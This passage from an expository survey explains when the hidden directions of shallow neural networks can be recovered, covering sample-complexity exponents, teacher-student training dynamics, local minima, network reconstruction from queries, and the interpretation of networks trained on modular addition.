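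The theorem also takes the space of inputs x as given, so applying it to a deep network requires choosing which layer's hidden vector to use as x. The recovered directions are those along which later computation reads that vector, and they can differ from the directions along which earlier layers write features into it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of superposition in which the hidden vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A later neuron that responds only to the first feature must read along a direction perpendicular to the second, such as (0.8, −0.6). Liu's algorithm would return this vector, which is 37 degrees away from (1, 0).

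Knowing the directions doesn't guarantee that the feature values can be recovered. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane. If all three have value 1, their contributions cancel and the hidden vector is the same as when all three are 0, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases, even if it is given the exact directions.

The function f also has to be additive. Some restriction like this is probably unavoidable, given the cryptographic hardness results for learning deeper networks when the learner can choose the inputs. The theorem allows f to be only approximately a sum of ridge functions, but the misfit counts towards ε, so it has to be as tiny as the output errors.

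Even an exactly additive function may not have one term per feature. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and take values 0 or 1. A later neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both features are present. This neuron is a single ridge function along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, so Liu's algorithm would correctly return the diagonal, which is neither feature's direction.

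Researchers who look for features in practice mostly work with different data. Sparse autoencoders, for example, learn directions from the hidden vectors a network produces on ordinary text, and the researchers neither choose those vectors nor observe a function of them. Shi and colleagues note this difference and conclude that a recovery theorem applies to a model's hidden vectors only if the theorem's assumptions hold for them, or if a further result covers the ways they fail. Liu's theorem allows for only one departure from its assumptions, the tiny error ε.

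Liu's paper contains pseudocode and proofs but no experiments, and there appears to be no public implementation. We therefore don't know how many queries the search would need, even on a small network with known directions, or how much output error it would tolerate in practice.

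## Does gradient descent find the hidden directions?

The algorithms described so far search for directions explicitly. Most people who train networks use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes a small change to all the weights, chosen to lower the error on the data fastest. To test whether this finds the true directions, researchers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. They know the teacher's directions, so they can check whether the student's neurons line up with them.

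Some student networks copy every teacher neuron. Others average several teacher neurons into one, or stop at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the error.

### One neuron and a random start

Suppose the teacher is a single neuron g(v·x) and the student is a single neuron s(u·x), where u and v both have length 1. The overlap m = u·v measures how closely u aligns with v. If u starts as a random unit vector in d dimensions, its squared coordinates add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average, and the initial overlap is typically about 1/√d in size. In 10,000 dimensions this is 0.01, so u and v start more than 89 degrees apart.

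For Gaussian inputs, the average of g(v·x)s(u·x) equals a constant plus

α₁β₁m + α₂β₂m² + α₃β₃m³ + …,

where α_j and β_j are the Hermite coefficients of g and s. The coefficient α_j is the average of g(z)He_j(z) for a standard normal z, divided by √j!. Training increases this sum. When m is 0.01, each power of m is a hundred times smaller than the one before, so the lowest power with a nonzero coefficient determines how training begins. The information exponent of g is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which α_j is not zero. We write it as p and assume that β_p is nonzero and has the same sign as α_p.

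The information exponent determines how many samples the student needs in one-pass training, which uses each sample for a single step and then discards it. A rough calculation, leaving out constants, goes as follows:

1. With step size η, one step raises the overlap by about ηm^(p−1) on average.
2. The input x has length about √d, so the step also moves u by about η√d in an almost random direction. Rescaling u to length 1 then reduces the overlap by about η²dm.
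3. The gain exceeds the loss only if η is below m^(p−2)/d. For p ≥ 2, this requires a step size of about d^(−p/2) at the start.
4. Doubling the overlap takes about m^(2−p)/η steps, or d^(p−1) at the start.

If p is greater than 2, later doublings take fewer steps, so the total is about d^(p−1) samples. If p = 2, every doubling takes about d steps and the number of doublings grows like log d, so the total is about d log d samples. If p = 1, roughly d samples are enough with a step size of about 1/d. Gérard Ben Arous and co-authors proved bounds of this kind in 2021.

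| Response | Information exponent | One-pass samples | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(t) | 1 | d | 1,000 |
| t² | 2 | d log d | 7,000 |
| t³ − 3t | 3 | d² | 1,000,000 |
| t⁴ − 6t² + 3 | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |

Most of this time passes before the student makes visible progress. For the last two responses, the first doubling of a tiny overlap is the slowest part of training.

### Other functions of the output

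The information exponent limits methods that use only the output times a function of the input. Let y = t³ − 3t with t = v·x. The average of yx is zero, but the average of y³x is 324v, which points exactly along the hidden direction. A learner that first cubes the outputs therefore faces a problem with exponent 1 instead of 3. (In practice it would use a bounded function, because a few huge outputs dominate the average of a cube.)

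The generative exponent is the smallest degree k for which some function T of the output makes the average of T(y)He_k(v·x) nonzero. It is 1 for t³ − 3t and 2 for t⁴ − 6t² + 3. The second response is even, so it gives the same output for v·x and −v·x, and the average of T(y)(v·x) is zero for every T. The exponent never exceeds 2 for a polynomial response, because the most extreme outputs come from large values of |v·x|, and a T that selects those outputs makes the average of T(y)((v·x)² − 1) positive.

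When the generative exponent k is at most 2, about d samples are enough to find the direction. For larger k, it takes about d^(k/2). Alex Damian and co-authors showed in 2024 that two broad classes of efficient algorithms, statistical-query and low-degree polynomial algorithms, need at least about this many samples.

Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, extended the definition to functions of several hidden projections. A learner may find these directions in stages, starting at the lowest degree at which some function T of the output y correlates with a polynomial of the hidden projections. It keeps the directions that this correlation reveals. At the next stage, T may depend on the projections already found as well as on y, which can reveal more directions at a low degree. The generative leap exponent is the largest degree that any stage requires. Damian and colleagues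 prove the same dependence on d as for one direction, and their algorithm doesn't need to be given the function that combines the projections.

One example is the sign of a product of four projections. Its output takes only two values, so transforming the output doesn't help. A polynomial correlates with this function only if it has a term containing an odd power of every projection, so the exponent is 4 and the learner needs about d² samples. For ReLU networks, including deep ones with biases, the exponent is at most 2.

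About d samples are therefore enough to find the span of the directions in a ReLU network, but only if the network is a fixed function of a fixed number of projections. This result doesn't cover the triangle-wave network from the section on hardness, because its wave oscillates faster as d grows. The algorithm also returns only a subspace, so a learner still has to find the individual neurons within it.

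### Using each sample more than once

Gradient descent can gain access to other functions of the output by using the same samples twice. Suppose the student has activation s(t) = t², the step size is c/d, and t is the student's projection u·x. The first step adds (c/d)·2ty·x to u. Since x has squared length about d, the projection onto this same x becomes about t + 2cty. The next gradient on the sample then contains the factor

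2y(t + 2cty) = 2ty + 4cty²,

so the squared output now enters the training. Several groups used this effect in 2024 to show that gradient descent with reused samples depends on the generative exponent rather than the information exponent.

Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, point out that this does not help with even responses such as t². The exponent of these responses is 2 whatever the learner does to the outputs, so one-pass training still needs about d log d samples, at least with step sizes up to order 1/d. They therefore studied whether full-batch training, which uses all n samples at every step, can succeed with about d samples.

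For t² and a loss that rewards correlation with the output, gradient descent can't find the hidden direction v. Full-batch training finds the leading eigenvector of the matrix that sums y·xxᵀ over the samples, and a single large output can dominate this matrix. With 3,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, the largest output is about 13. That sample contributes about 13 × 1,000 = 13,000 along its own input, while the whole data set contributes about 9,000 along v, so the student aligns with that sample's input instead of v. Kovačević and colleagues prove that the final overlap with v tends to zero when the number of samples n grows more slowly than d log d, where d is the dimension.

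Capping the response at a fixed value removes these large outputs. When teacher and student both use the capped response, full-batch training achieves weak recovery with about d samples, meaning that the overlap stays above a positive constant as d grows. One-pass training still needs d log d samples. With the squared error and small starting weights, full-batch training also achieves strong recovery, in which the distance to v or −v tends to zero, after a number of steps proportional to log d. The saving in samples is only a logarithmic factor, but in these proofs it comes from reusing data, since both methods use the same capped response.

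### A race between directions

When there are many teacher neurons, a student neuron starts with a small overlap with each. If the information exponent p is above 2, the largest overlap outgrows the others by a wide margin. For p = 3, an overlap grows at a rate proportional to its own square. If a student neuron starts with overlaps of 0.03 and 0.02 with two perpendicular directions, the second is still only about 0.05 when the first reaches 0.5. For p = 2, both overlaps grow by the same factor at first, so their ratio stays at 3 to 2 and the neuron moves toward a mixture of the two directions.

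Oko and colleagues use this race to learn a sum of M ridge functions whose response functions are unknown polynomials, all with the same information exponent p > 2. For M of at least order √d, one-pass training of the first layer takes about Md^(p−1) samples, up to logarithmic factors. The directions must be nearly perpendicular, as random directions are when M grows more slowly than √d by a small power of d. The training rule leaves out the interaction between student neurons, so each neuron trains independently and several may reach the same direction. For responses with exponent 1 or 2, Oko and colleagues suggest first fitting a quadratic function and subtracting it from the outputs.

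ReLU neurons have exponent 1, so without such preparation a student neuron first detects the weighted sum of all the hidden directions. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a loss that ignores the interaction between student neurons cannot get past this stage when the teacher's neurons have output weight 1 and equal angles of at most 90 degrees between them. Among student neurons of length 1, that loss is smallest when they all point along the average of the teacher's directions. For 16 perpendicular teacher neurons, this average is about 76 degrees from each of them. The ordinary squared error includes the interaction between student neurons, which is the only part of the loss that can separate them.

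Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyse how student neurons compete under the squared error in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*. The teacher has r perpendicular directions and an even response such as |t|. The student has many neurons with random weight vectors w_i of length about 1. Each neuron's output weight equals the squared length of its weight vector, so a neuron with a short weight vector contributes little. Zhou and colleagues call the average squared length the network's mass.

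As the section on moments explained, the squared error splits into one term for each Hermite degree. Training reduces these terms in order:

- Degree 0 fits the average output, which fixes the total mass at about r.
- Degree 2 moves mass from irrelevant directions into the span of the teacher's directions.
- Degree 4 and above move mass from neurons that point between the teacher's directions to neurons aligned with one of them.

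Once the total mass is fixed, one neuron can grow only if others shrink. The middle stage, like the second moment, finds only the span of the hidden directions. The three stages end at times proportional to 1/r, 1 and r, up to logarithmic factors, so most of the training time is spent separating the individual directions within that span.

The theorem requires at least d³ student neurons, slightly more than d³ samples and a number of directions between roughly log² d and log³ d. It also assumes that the training rule is modified for a short period. For d = 100, the theorem requires at least a million student neurons, but Zhou and colleagues observed the same stages under ordinary gradient descent with 20 teacher neurons, 250 student neurons and 50,000 samples. They note that the bounds are not meant to be optimal.

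### Two ReLU neurons collapse and then split

Even with only two ReLU neurons, the student goes through a long period in which it predicts fairly well but has found neither direction. Li and colleagues study a teacher ReLU(v₁·x) + ReLU(v₂·x), with an angle α of at most 90 degrees between v₁ and v₂, and a student of the same form with small starting weights. They assume unlimited data and infinitely small training steps (gradient flow).

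Both student neurons first turn towards the bisector of v₁ and v₂, because the degree-1 signal points there. They then grow until their sum matches the best single-neuron fit to the teacher. For perpendicular teacher neurons, the average squared error at this point is about 0.18, compared with an average squared teacher output of 1.32. The difference v₁ − v₂ appears only in the degree-2 signal, which is much weaker at the start.

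This configuration is a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the error falls in some directions. If one student neuron moves slightly towards v₁ and the other towards v₂, their separation grows exponentially until each reaches its own teacher neuron. Li and colleagues prove that every point with zero gradient and two nonzero student neurons is either a saddle or an exact solution. The student eventually recovers both directions from almost every starting point.

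The delay depends on the angle. Near the saddle, the separation grows in proportion to e^(μt), where t is training time. By their formula, μ is about 0.60 at 90 degrees and 0.056 at 10 degrees, so the same relative growth takes about ten times as long at 10 degrees. The error on the plateau at that angle is already below 0.0003, so someone watching the error might stop training before the neurons separate.

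The dimension d matters less. At a random start, the initial separation within the plane of v₁ and v₂ shrinks like 1/√d, which adds a term proportional to log d to the waiting time. In experiments with five random starts per setting, the time to leave the bisector grew roughly linearly with log d, and the remaining time stayed almost constant.

### Local minima with reversed neurons

With more neurons, gradient descent can get stuck at the wrong directions. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) studied students trained on unlimited Gaussian data to match bias-free ReLU teachers with perpendicular directions. All output weights in both networks were fixed at 1. When the two networks have the same number of neurons, many runs end at local minima, which Huang and colleagues classify by how many student neurons point away from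 their teacher neurons.

Such a minimum can be stable because a reversed ReLU neuron differs from the correct one only by a linear function. If a student neuron points along −v_i instead of v_i, the other student neurons can supply some of the missing v_i·x by tilting towards v_i. Gradually rotating the reversed neuron towards v_i then no longer reduces the error.

By a rough calculation, this adjustment can be small. Half of a ReLU's response is linear, so if 16 correctly oriented neurons of length 1 shared the missing linear function equally, each would need an extra v_i/8, which would turn it by about seven degrees. A student can therefore have a clearly nonzero error while its directions, up to sign, are fairly close to the true ones.

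Huang and colleagues ran 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 neurons. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in each state.

| Final state | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 13.1 | 59.3 | 99.6 |
| One reversed neuron | 27.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two reversed neurons | 29.1 | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| Three reversed neurons | 18.9 | 10.8 | 0.3 |
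| Four reversed neurons | 7.6 | 9.0 | 0 |

One extra neuron removes the minima with one reversed neuron, but minima with two or more can remain. The success rate for 19 student neurons is less certain than it appears in the table. In a separate comparison of training methods, Huang and colleagues report 77.5 percent for ordinary gradient descent and 99.5 percent when the output weights are also trained. Both sets of results show a large benefit from two extra neurons. The same local minima affect one-pass training, which follows gradient flow when the steps are small enough and d is large.

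### Students with too few neurons

A student with fewer neurons than its teacher can't represent every direction separately. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues studied what it learns instead in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (2023). Their teacher had k perpendicular directions and output weights of 1, and the student had n < k neurons with trainable output weights. Their proofs use the erf activation, an S-shaped function similar to tanh.

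One option is to divide the teacher's neurons into n groups and approximate each group with one of the n student neurons. Şimşek and colleagues prove that every such copy-average configuration has zero gradient. Among them, the error is smallest when n − 1 student neurons each copy one teacher neuron and the last approximates all the others. For example, when a student with two neurons approximates a teacher with four, averaging the teacher's neurons in two pairs gives an average squared error of about 0.046. Copying one and averaging the other three reduces it to about 0.041.

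The averaging neuron doesn't point along any true direction. With ten teacher neurons and four student neurons, it averages seven of the teachers, and its direction is about 68 degrees from each of them. Each of the other three student neurons copies one of the remaining teachers. All four student neurons have the same form, although the averaging neuron's output weight and the length of its weight vector differ from those of the copies.

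In experiments with erf, every run reached the best copy-average configuration when n was below about 0.46k. Above about 0.6k, every run ended with each student neuron near, but not exactly at, a different teacher neuron. Between these limits, both outcomes occurred. ReLU students ended in similar configurations, though usually not exact copies and averages. Because the random initialization affects which neurons are copied, two narrow students trained on the same teacher may learn different directions.

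### Reconstructing a network by imitation

Extra student neurons help training succeed, but they leave a network with more directions than its teacher. Flavio Martinelli and co-authors developed a way to remove the superfluous ones in *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023). Their method needs the teacher's numerical outputs, not only the class it chooses, and works in four steps:

1. Collect the teacher's outputs on a set of inputs.
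2. Train several students, each wider than the teacher, to reproduce these outputs from different random starts.
3. Pool the neurons of all the students and cluster those with similar weights.
4. Keep the neurons that appear consistently across students, replace each cluster by one neuron, and train the resulting network a little further.

The method relies on the fact that when a wide student matches the teacher on every input, each of its neurons either duplicates a teacher neuron, up to the symmetries described earlier, or belongs to a group whose contributions cancel or vanish. The duplicates are the same in every such student, while the superfluous neurons depend on the random initialization.

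*Expand-and-Cluster* reports a small test with 80 students of 4, 8, 16 or 32 neurons, trained on a teacher with four neurons and four inputs. The reconstruction reached zero error. The paper also reports reconstructions of teachers trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images. The reconstructed networks had almost the right number of neurons, and their outputs differed from the teachers' by about 10⁻⁴ in root mean square. Other reconstructions in the paper were of fully connected networks with several hidden layers.

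The largest one-hidden-layer MNIST teacher that the original method recovered had 256 hidden neurons. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) studied why it fails on larger ones. They trained teachers with 4 to 512 hidden neurons on MNIST and used students four times as wide. A teacher with 512 hidden neurons has about 407,000 parameters, while the data set contains 60,000 images.

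The measure of recovery was the cosine distance between matched teacher and student weight vectors, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. When the students trained on the teacher's outputs for the 60,000 original images, the average distance for the 512-neuron teacher was 0.715, an angle of 73 degrees, even though the training error was only about 10⁻⁴. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images of the same size, the students' error was about 5, so they had learned to imitate the teacher on digits without learning its function.

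Beiser and colleagues then extended the set of inputs to 180,000 images. Rotating the digits still left at least one neuron with a distance of 0.87, and adding independent noise between −1 and 1 to every pixel also failed. They attribute this to the high dimension of the inputs, which means that an arbitrary change to an image hardly alters a hidden neuron's projection. The inputs then cover too little of the neuron's response function for the students to determine its direction.

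Noise with a consistent sign worked much better. For each image, the researchers added one copy with noise between 0 and 1, which also brightens the whole image, and another with noise between −1 and 0, which darkens it. For a weight vector of length 1 with 784 equal entries, noise centred on zero typically changes the projection by about 0.6, whereas noise between 0 and 1 raises it by about 14. Real weight vectors have entries of both signs, so the difference is smaller, but the measured projections did vary more. The largest distance among the 512 neurons fell to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.05 degrees.

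With only 5,000 of the original images, the method recovered teachers with up to 32 neurons. Adding noise of a consistent sign raised the limit to 256. Recovering all 512 also required new images, each made by combining nine image patches in a grid. Grids alone recovered most neurons but missed some. The number of inputs therefore matters less than whether they move every hidden neuron through the bent part of its response.

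### The arrangement of the teacher's neurons

The teachers in these MNIST experiments came from training, while theoretical studies often draw the teacher's weights at random. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, compared three arrangements:

- In the most dissimilar teachers, the directions are spread as far apart as possible, and half the output weights are 1 and half are −1.
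- In the standard teachers, the weights are random and there are no biases.
- In the least dissimilar teachers, all directions lie within 22.5 degrees of a common axis, all output weights are 1, and the biases are evenly spaced between −0.5 and 0.5.

The networks were small, with 2 to 16 inputs and 2 to 16 teacher neurons. For each combination they tested, the researchers made ten teachers per arrangement and trained 50 students on each, using 10,000 Gaussian inputs. They counted a run as successful only if the squared error fell below 10⁻¹⁸, a level that separates exact solutions from good predictions. The study measures how often a student finds an exact solution, which reconstruction depends on, but the researchers did not run the clustering method.

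In almost all settings, students succeeded most often on the most dissimilar teachers and least often on the most similar ones. They succeeded less often when the teacher had more neurons and more often when the input had more dimensions. The results were similar for tanh and for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

Many failures happened because a student neuron's crease moved beyond all the data. The neuron is then either inactive on every input or linear on every input, and it no longer has a visible crease for its direction to match. An inactive neuron receives no gradient, so it stays inactive. In other failed runs, the creases were still among the data, but training had settled at an ordinary local minimum. Most failures were of the first kind when the teacher's output weights all had the same sign, and more were of the second kind when the signs were mixed.

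The most and least dissimilar teachers differ in their angles, signs and biases, so the main comparison can't isolate one cause. Sandbrink and colleagues therefore tested teachers with spread-out directions and the same sign, and teachers with clustered directions and mixed signs. Both kinds did only slightly better than the least dissimilar teachers, so a high success rate required both spread-out directions and mixed signs.

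These experiments also show how much the two-neuron guarantee depends on its assumptions. For two same-sign ReLU neurons without biases, the researchers found no false minima with unlimited data and output weights that adjust instantly. But with finite data and ordinary training of all the parameters, many students failed. Making the output weights learn faster and the hidden biases more slowly kept many creases from leaving the data and raised the success rate considerably. Replacing gradient flow with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, did not produce these improvements.

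### When several students agree

Agreement between students is good evidence for a direction only if training has gone far enough. Students with small starting weights all pass close to the bisector of two nearby ReLU neurons, from any random start. If training stopped there, they would share a direction that belongs to neither neuron. In the 10-degree example, the remaining error would be below 0.0003, so small that it would be easy to miss. The MNIST experiments show that the error on the training inputs may also be small when the students have not learned the teacher's function on other inputs.

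Trained neurons are therefore most likely to align with true directions when the directions are far apart, the student has at least a few more neurons than the teacher, and the inputs vary enough along every direction. If any of these conditions isn't met, some neurons are likely to represent averages of directions or fit only the training data. Training must also continue after the predictions look good. Identifying the superfluous neurons in a wide student requires comparing networks trained from several random starts, even when the student's error is zero.

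## What do the directions say about what a trained network computes?

A list of directions, response functions and output weights describes a shallow network completely, but to understand what the network computes, we usually have to consider its neurons together. For example, the triangle-wave network from the section on hardness has hundreds of neurons, which together compute one regular wave along a single direction.

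### Reading a shallow network

The procedure below works for any shallow network if we know its weights or responses and have a sample of the inputs it normally receives.

1. Merge neurons that lie along the same line, including those that face opposite ways, by adding their responses into one curve. Merge nearly parallel neurons only if this hardly changes the output on the data.
2. Subtract from each curve its best-fitting straight line and collect these lines into one linear term. Plot what remains of each curve over the projections that occur in the data.
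3. Rank the terms by their share of the output's variance on the data.
4. Look for terms that work together, and plot their sum.

Merging matters because neurons along one line can look different from their sum. For example, s(t) and −s(t − 1) both grow without limit in magnitude, but their sum rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. We collect the linear terms into one because the function doesn't determine how to divide its linear part among the neurons.

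One good way to measure a term's share of the output is to divide its covariance with the output by the output's variance. These shares add up to 1, though some can be negative. A term's own variance can be misleading. In the earlier pair of neurons, with output weights 100 and −100 and directions 0.01 radians apart, each neuron's term has a variance of about 3,400 for Gaussian inputs, but their sum has a variance of only about 0.5. Each neuron's share is one half. When a term varies far more than the whole output, other terms must be cancelling most of its variation, so we should interpret them together.

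### Two terms that compute an interaction

Terms can also work together without cancelling. Consider

f(x) = |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|,

which is a network of four ReLU neurons along the two diagonals of the plane. One response curve is a V and the other an upside-down V. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, each term has half of the variance. Neither plot suggests what the network computes, which is

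f(x) = 2 sign(x₁x₂) min(|x₁|, |x₂|).

The output is positive when the inputs have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. Its magnitude is twice that of the input closer to zero. For example, f is 2 at (3, 1), −2 at (3, −1) and 0 at (3, 0). Changing one input has no effect while the other is zero.

We can detect such an interaction by comparing the effect of changing both inputs with the effects of changing each one alone:

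f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, 0) − f(0, x₂) + f(0, 0).

This is zero for every function of the form g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂). Here it equals f itself, so the network computes only the interaction. When x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, |x₁ + x₂| equals |x₁| + |x₂|, so the interaction comes entirely from |x₁ − x₂|. When their signs differ, it comes entirely from |x₁ + x₂|. Someone who studied only one of the terms would therefore find the interaction in only one of these two cases.

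The directions show where to look for interactions, because two inputs in a sum of ridge functions can interact only through a term whose direction has nonzero weights on both. The product x₁x₂ is also a sum of ridge functions, with squares in place of absolute values, but squares do not determine the directions uniquely.

### A trained example: modular addition

Addition modulo 23 works like adding hours on a clock with 23 hours, so 15 + 12 gives 4. Researchers often train small networks on this kind of task because the learned weights have a regular structure. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Andrey Gromov, 2023) gives periodic weights that solve the task, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trained network in detail.

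The network's input has 23 entries, one for each number from 0 to 22. For the sum 3 + 5, the entries for 3 and 5 are 1 and the others are 0. A hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons without biases feeds 23 outputs, and the largest output gives the answer. Each output is a weighted sum of the same neurons, with its own weights.

After training, each neuron's weights formed a cosine wave. The input weight for the number j was close to

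α cos(2πkj/23 + φ),

and the weight on output j was close to β cos(2πkj/23 + 2φ). The sizes α and β were similar for all neurons, while the frequency k, a whole number from 1 to 11, and the phase φ varied. All 11 frequencies occurred.

Every wave of frequency k is a combination of one cosine and one sine, so the weight vectors of all neurons with that frequency lie in one plane of the 23-dimensional input space. The 512 directions lie in 11 such planes, with about 47 in each. A neuron's phase gives its direction within the plane, and He and colleagues found that the phases were spread almost evenly. The starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. Two runs can therefore produce the same planes without sharing a single neuron, so comparing students from several random starts is less useful.

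The planes show how the network adds. For frequency 1, we can place the number j on a circle at an angle of 360j/23 degrees, so 3 is at 47 degrees and 5 is at 78 degrees. Adding the two points as vectors gives a vector whose angle is halfway between theirs, at 62.6 degrees. Twice this angle is 125 degrees, the position of 8. The neurons double this angle because each one has its largest output weights at twice the angle of its own direction.

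One frequency is not enough. The numbers 0 and 11 are almost opposite each other on this circle, so their sum is a very short vector and the neurons barely respond. Other frequencies arrange the numbers differently and fill the gap. For a squared activation, evenly spread phases and equally many neurons at each frequency, He and colleagues prove that output j is proportional to

−1 + 11.5·[j = x + y] + 5.75·[j = 2x] + 5.75·[j = 2y],

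where x and y are the numbers to add and a bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo 23 and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5, this gives 10.5 for the correct answer 8, 4.75 for 6 and 10, and −1 for everything else. The formula therefore also predicts which wrong answers come closest. For ReLU, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that cosine weights with random phases give the right answer with probability tending to 1 as the width grows.

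### How good is the evidence?

The network that He and colleagues trained on all 529 pairs of numbers answered every sum correctly. A lookup table of those pairs would have done equally well, so we can infer little from this accuracy about how the network works.

Replacing the activation after training is a better test. Neurons with phases φ and φ + π receive opposite projections but have the same output weights, so their contributions add if the activation is even and cancel if it is odd. The network should therefore keep working if we replace ReLU with |t| or t², and fail if we replace it with t or t³. He et al. measured 100 percent accuracy with |t|, t² and t⁴, but only 4.1 percent with t and 3.6 percent with t³, where guessing would give 4.3 percent.

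The shape of the waves depends on the setting. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks of 256 ReLU neurons to add modulo 97, using 30 percent of the pairs and separate input weights for the two numbers. Their input weights looked more like square waves, with most entries near one of two values. In an ideal square wave, the components at three and five times the main frequency are 1/3 and 1/5 as strong as the component at the main frequency. In Swaroop's networks, these ratios rose with width but reached only 0.22 and 0.07.

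The prediction about the phases was more accurate. With separate input weights, the output phase should equal the sum of the two input phases. Among neurons with one clearly dominant frequency, the correlation between the output phase and this sum was 0.9986 over 15 random starts. Silencing the remaining neurons changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average.

Swaroop also replaced all the weights with ideal waves, keeping only each neuron's main frequency and phases. The output weights became cosines, and the input weights became either square waves or cosines. The table gives the percent accuracy on pairs not used in training. In the noisy case, 30 percent of the training answers were wrong.

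| Network | Trained weights | Square input waves | Cosine input waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, end of training | 99.98 | 99.9 | 99.96 |
| Correct answers, just after memorising them | 0.0 | 85.2 | 81.0 |
| Noisy answers, end of training | 0.4 | 95.8 | 94.3 |

The same replacement applied to random weights gave about 1 percent accuracy, so the method does not create the solution by itself. Swaroop concludes that the network already contains the algorithm when it has only memorised its training examples. It does already contain the frequencies and phases. But a faithful description of a network should reproduce its mistakes as well as its correct answers, and the trained network in the last row gets more than 99 percent of new sums wrong, so the idealised network can't describe what that network computes. The replacement makes all neurons equally strong and removes their biases,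 which changes the function substantially.

Tanh networks were an exception, as the square-wave replacement reduced their accuracy from 99.6 percent to 0.8 percent. Their phases obey the same sum rule only up to half a turn, and Swaroop leaves identifying their algorithm to future work.

Theory gives a reason to expect each neuron to have a single frequency. According to *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), Morwani and co-authors proved a theorem about networks with squared activations and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, where p is the modulus. By this theorem, among such networks with weights of a given size, those that separate right from wrong answers by the largest margin have one frequency per neuron, phases that add up, and every frequency in use.

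Even so, the same weights can be described in more than one way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the neurons by the groups of numbers that activate them. With modulus 66, for example, a cosine of frequency 11 is positive exactly on the numbers that leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 5 when divided by 6. If the frequency and the modulus have no common factor, the groups are only approximate. The network combines many such groups to identify the answer, much as the Chinese remainder theorem determines a number from its remainders.

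McCracken and colleagues also found that, for modulus n, networks with one hidden layer and the input coding described above use about n/2 frequencies. Networks with more layers or a trained input coding use far fewer, and the number grows like log n. The directions in a trained network therefore depend on its design as well as on the task.

### Models designed for reading

Instead of interpreting a finished network, one can fit a model that is easier to read from the start. An additive index model is a sum of ridge functions g₁(v₁·x) + … + g_k(v_k·x) in which the data determine both the directions and the response curves. Projection pursuit is an early example. A neural additive model fixes the directions as the coordinate axes and uses a small neural network for each curve:

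f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d).

Liu notes that neural additive models are a special case of the sums in the theorem on unknown response functions. Each curve belongs to one named input, so nobody has to interpret a direction. But the model can't represent interactions between inputs. For |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| with independent normal inputs, the best neural additive model is zero everywhere, because the average output at any fixed value of x₁ or x₂ is zero. An additive index model with two terms fits the function exactly, but its user has to notice that the terms work together.

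Engineers use such sums to simplify models of physical systems. In *Tensor-based Multi-layer Decoupling*, De Jonghe, Usevich and colleagues (2026) describe how to obtain one from a known function with several outputs. At each input x, the matrix of first derivatives has the form

J(x) = W₁ D(x) W₀,

where the rows of W₀ are the directions, W₁ contains the output weights, and D(x) is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of the responses. Only D(x) changes from one input to another. Stacking these matrices for many inputs gives a three-way table, and decomposing the table gives the directions. One can then estimate the response curves, which engineers can sometimes relate to physical parts of the system. With a single output, each J(x) is just one gradient, so the stack is an ordinary matrix and its factors are not unique.

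### The average gradient outer product

Gradients of a single output still reveal which subspace matters. The average gradient outer product of f is the matrix

M = average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

over the data. In a sum of neurons, every gradient is a combination of the hidden directions. The eigenvectors of M with nonzero eigenvalues therefore lie in the span of those directions, and usually fill it.

The matrix does not separate the directions within the span. For |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|, the gradient is always (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) or (0, −2), so it never points along either diagonal. With independent normal inputs, M is twice the identity matrix on the plane, and every direction in the plane is an eigenvector. With 98 more inputs that the network ignored, M would identify the two relevant dimensions out of 100 but would not single out the diagonals. In the modular addition network, the directions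 span 22 of the 23 input dimensions, so knowing the span hardly helps.

If f is unknown, one can first fit a model to the data and average the gradients of that model. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, May 2026) proves that these gradients can be useful even when the model does not predict well. The model is kernel ridge regression, which predicts the output at a new input from a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs.

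One of their test functions shows why this works. Let t = v·x be the projection onto a hidden direction v, and let

f(x) = t + (t⁴ − 6t² + 3)/√24.

For Gaussian inputs, the linear part and the degree-4 part each contribute half of the variance. When d is large and the number of samples is between d and d², kernel ridge regression learns only the linear part, so its average squared error stays near half the variance of the output. But the gradient of the linear part is v everywhere, so M is close to vvᵀ and its leading eigenvector approximates v. In 100 dimensions, 1,000 samples fall in this range, while learning the degree-4 part with the same method takes on the order of d⁴, or 100 million, samples.

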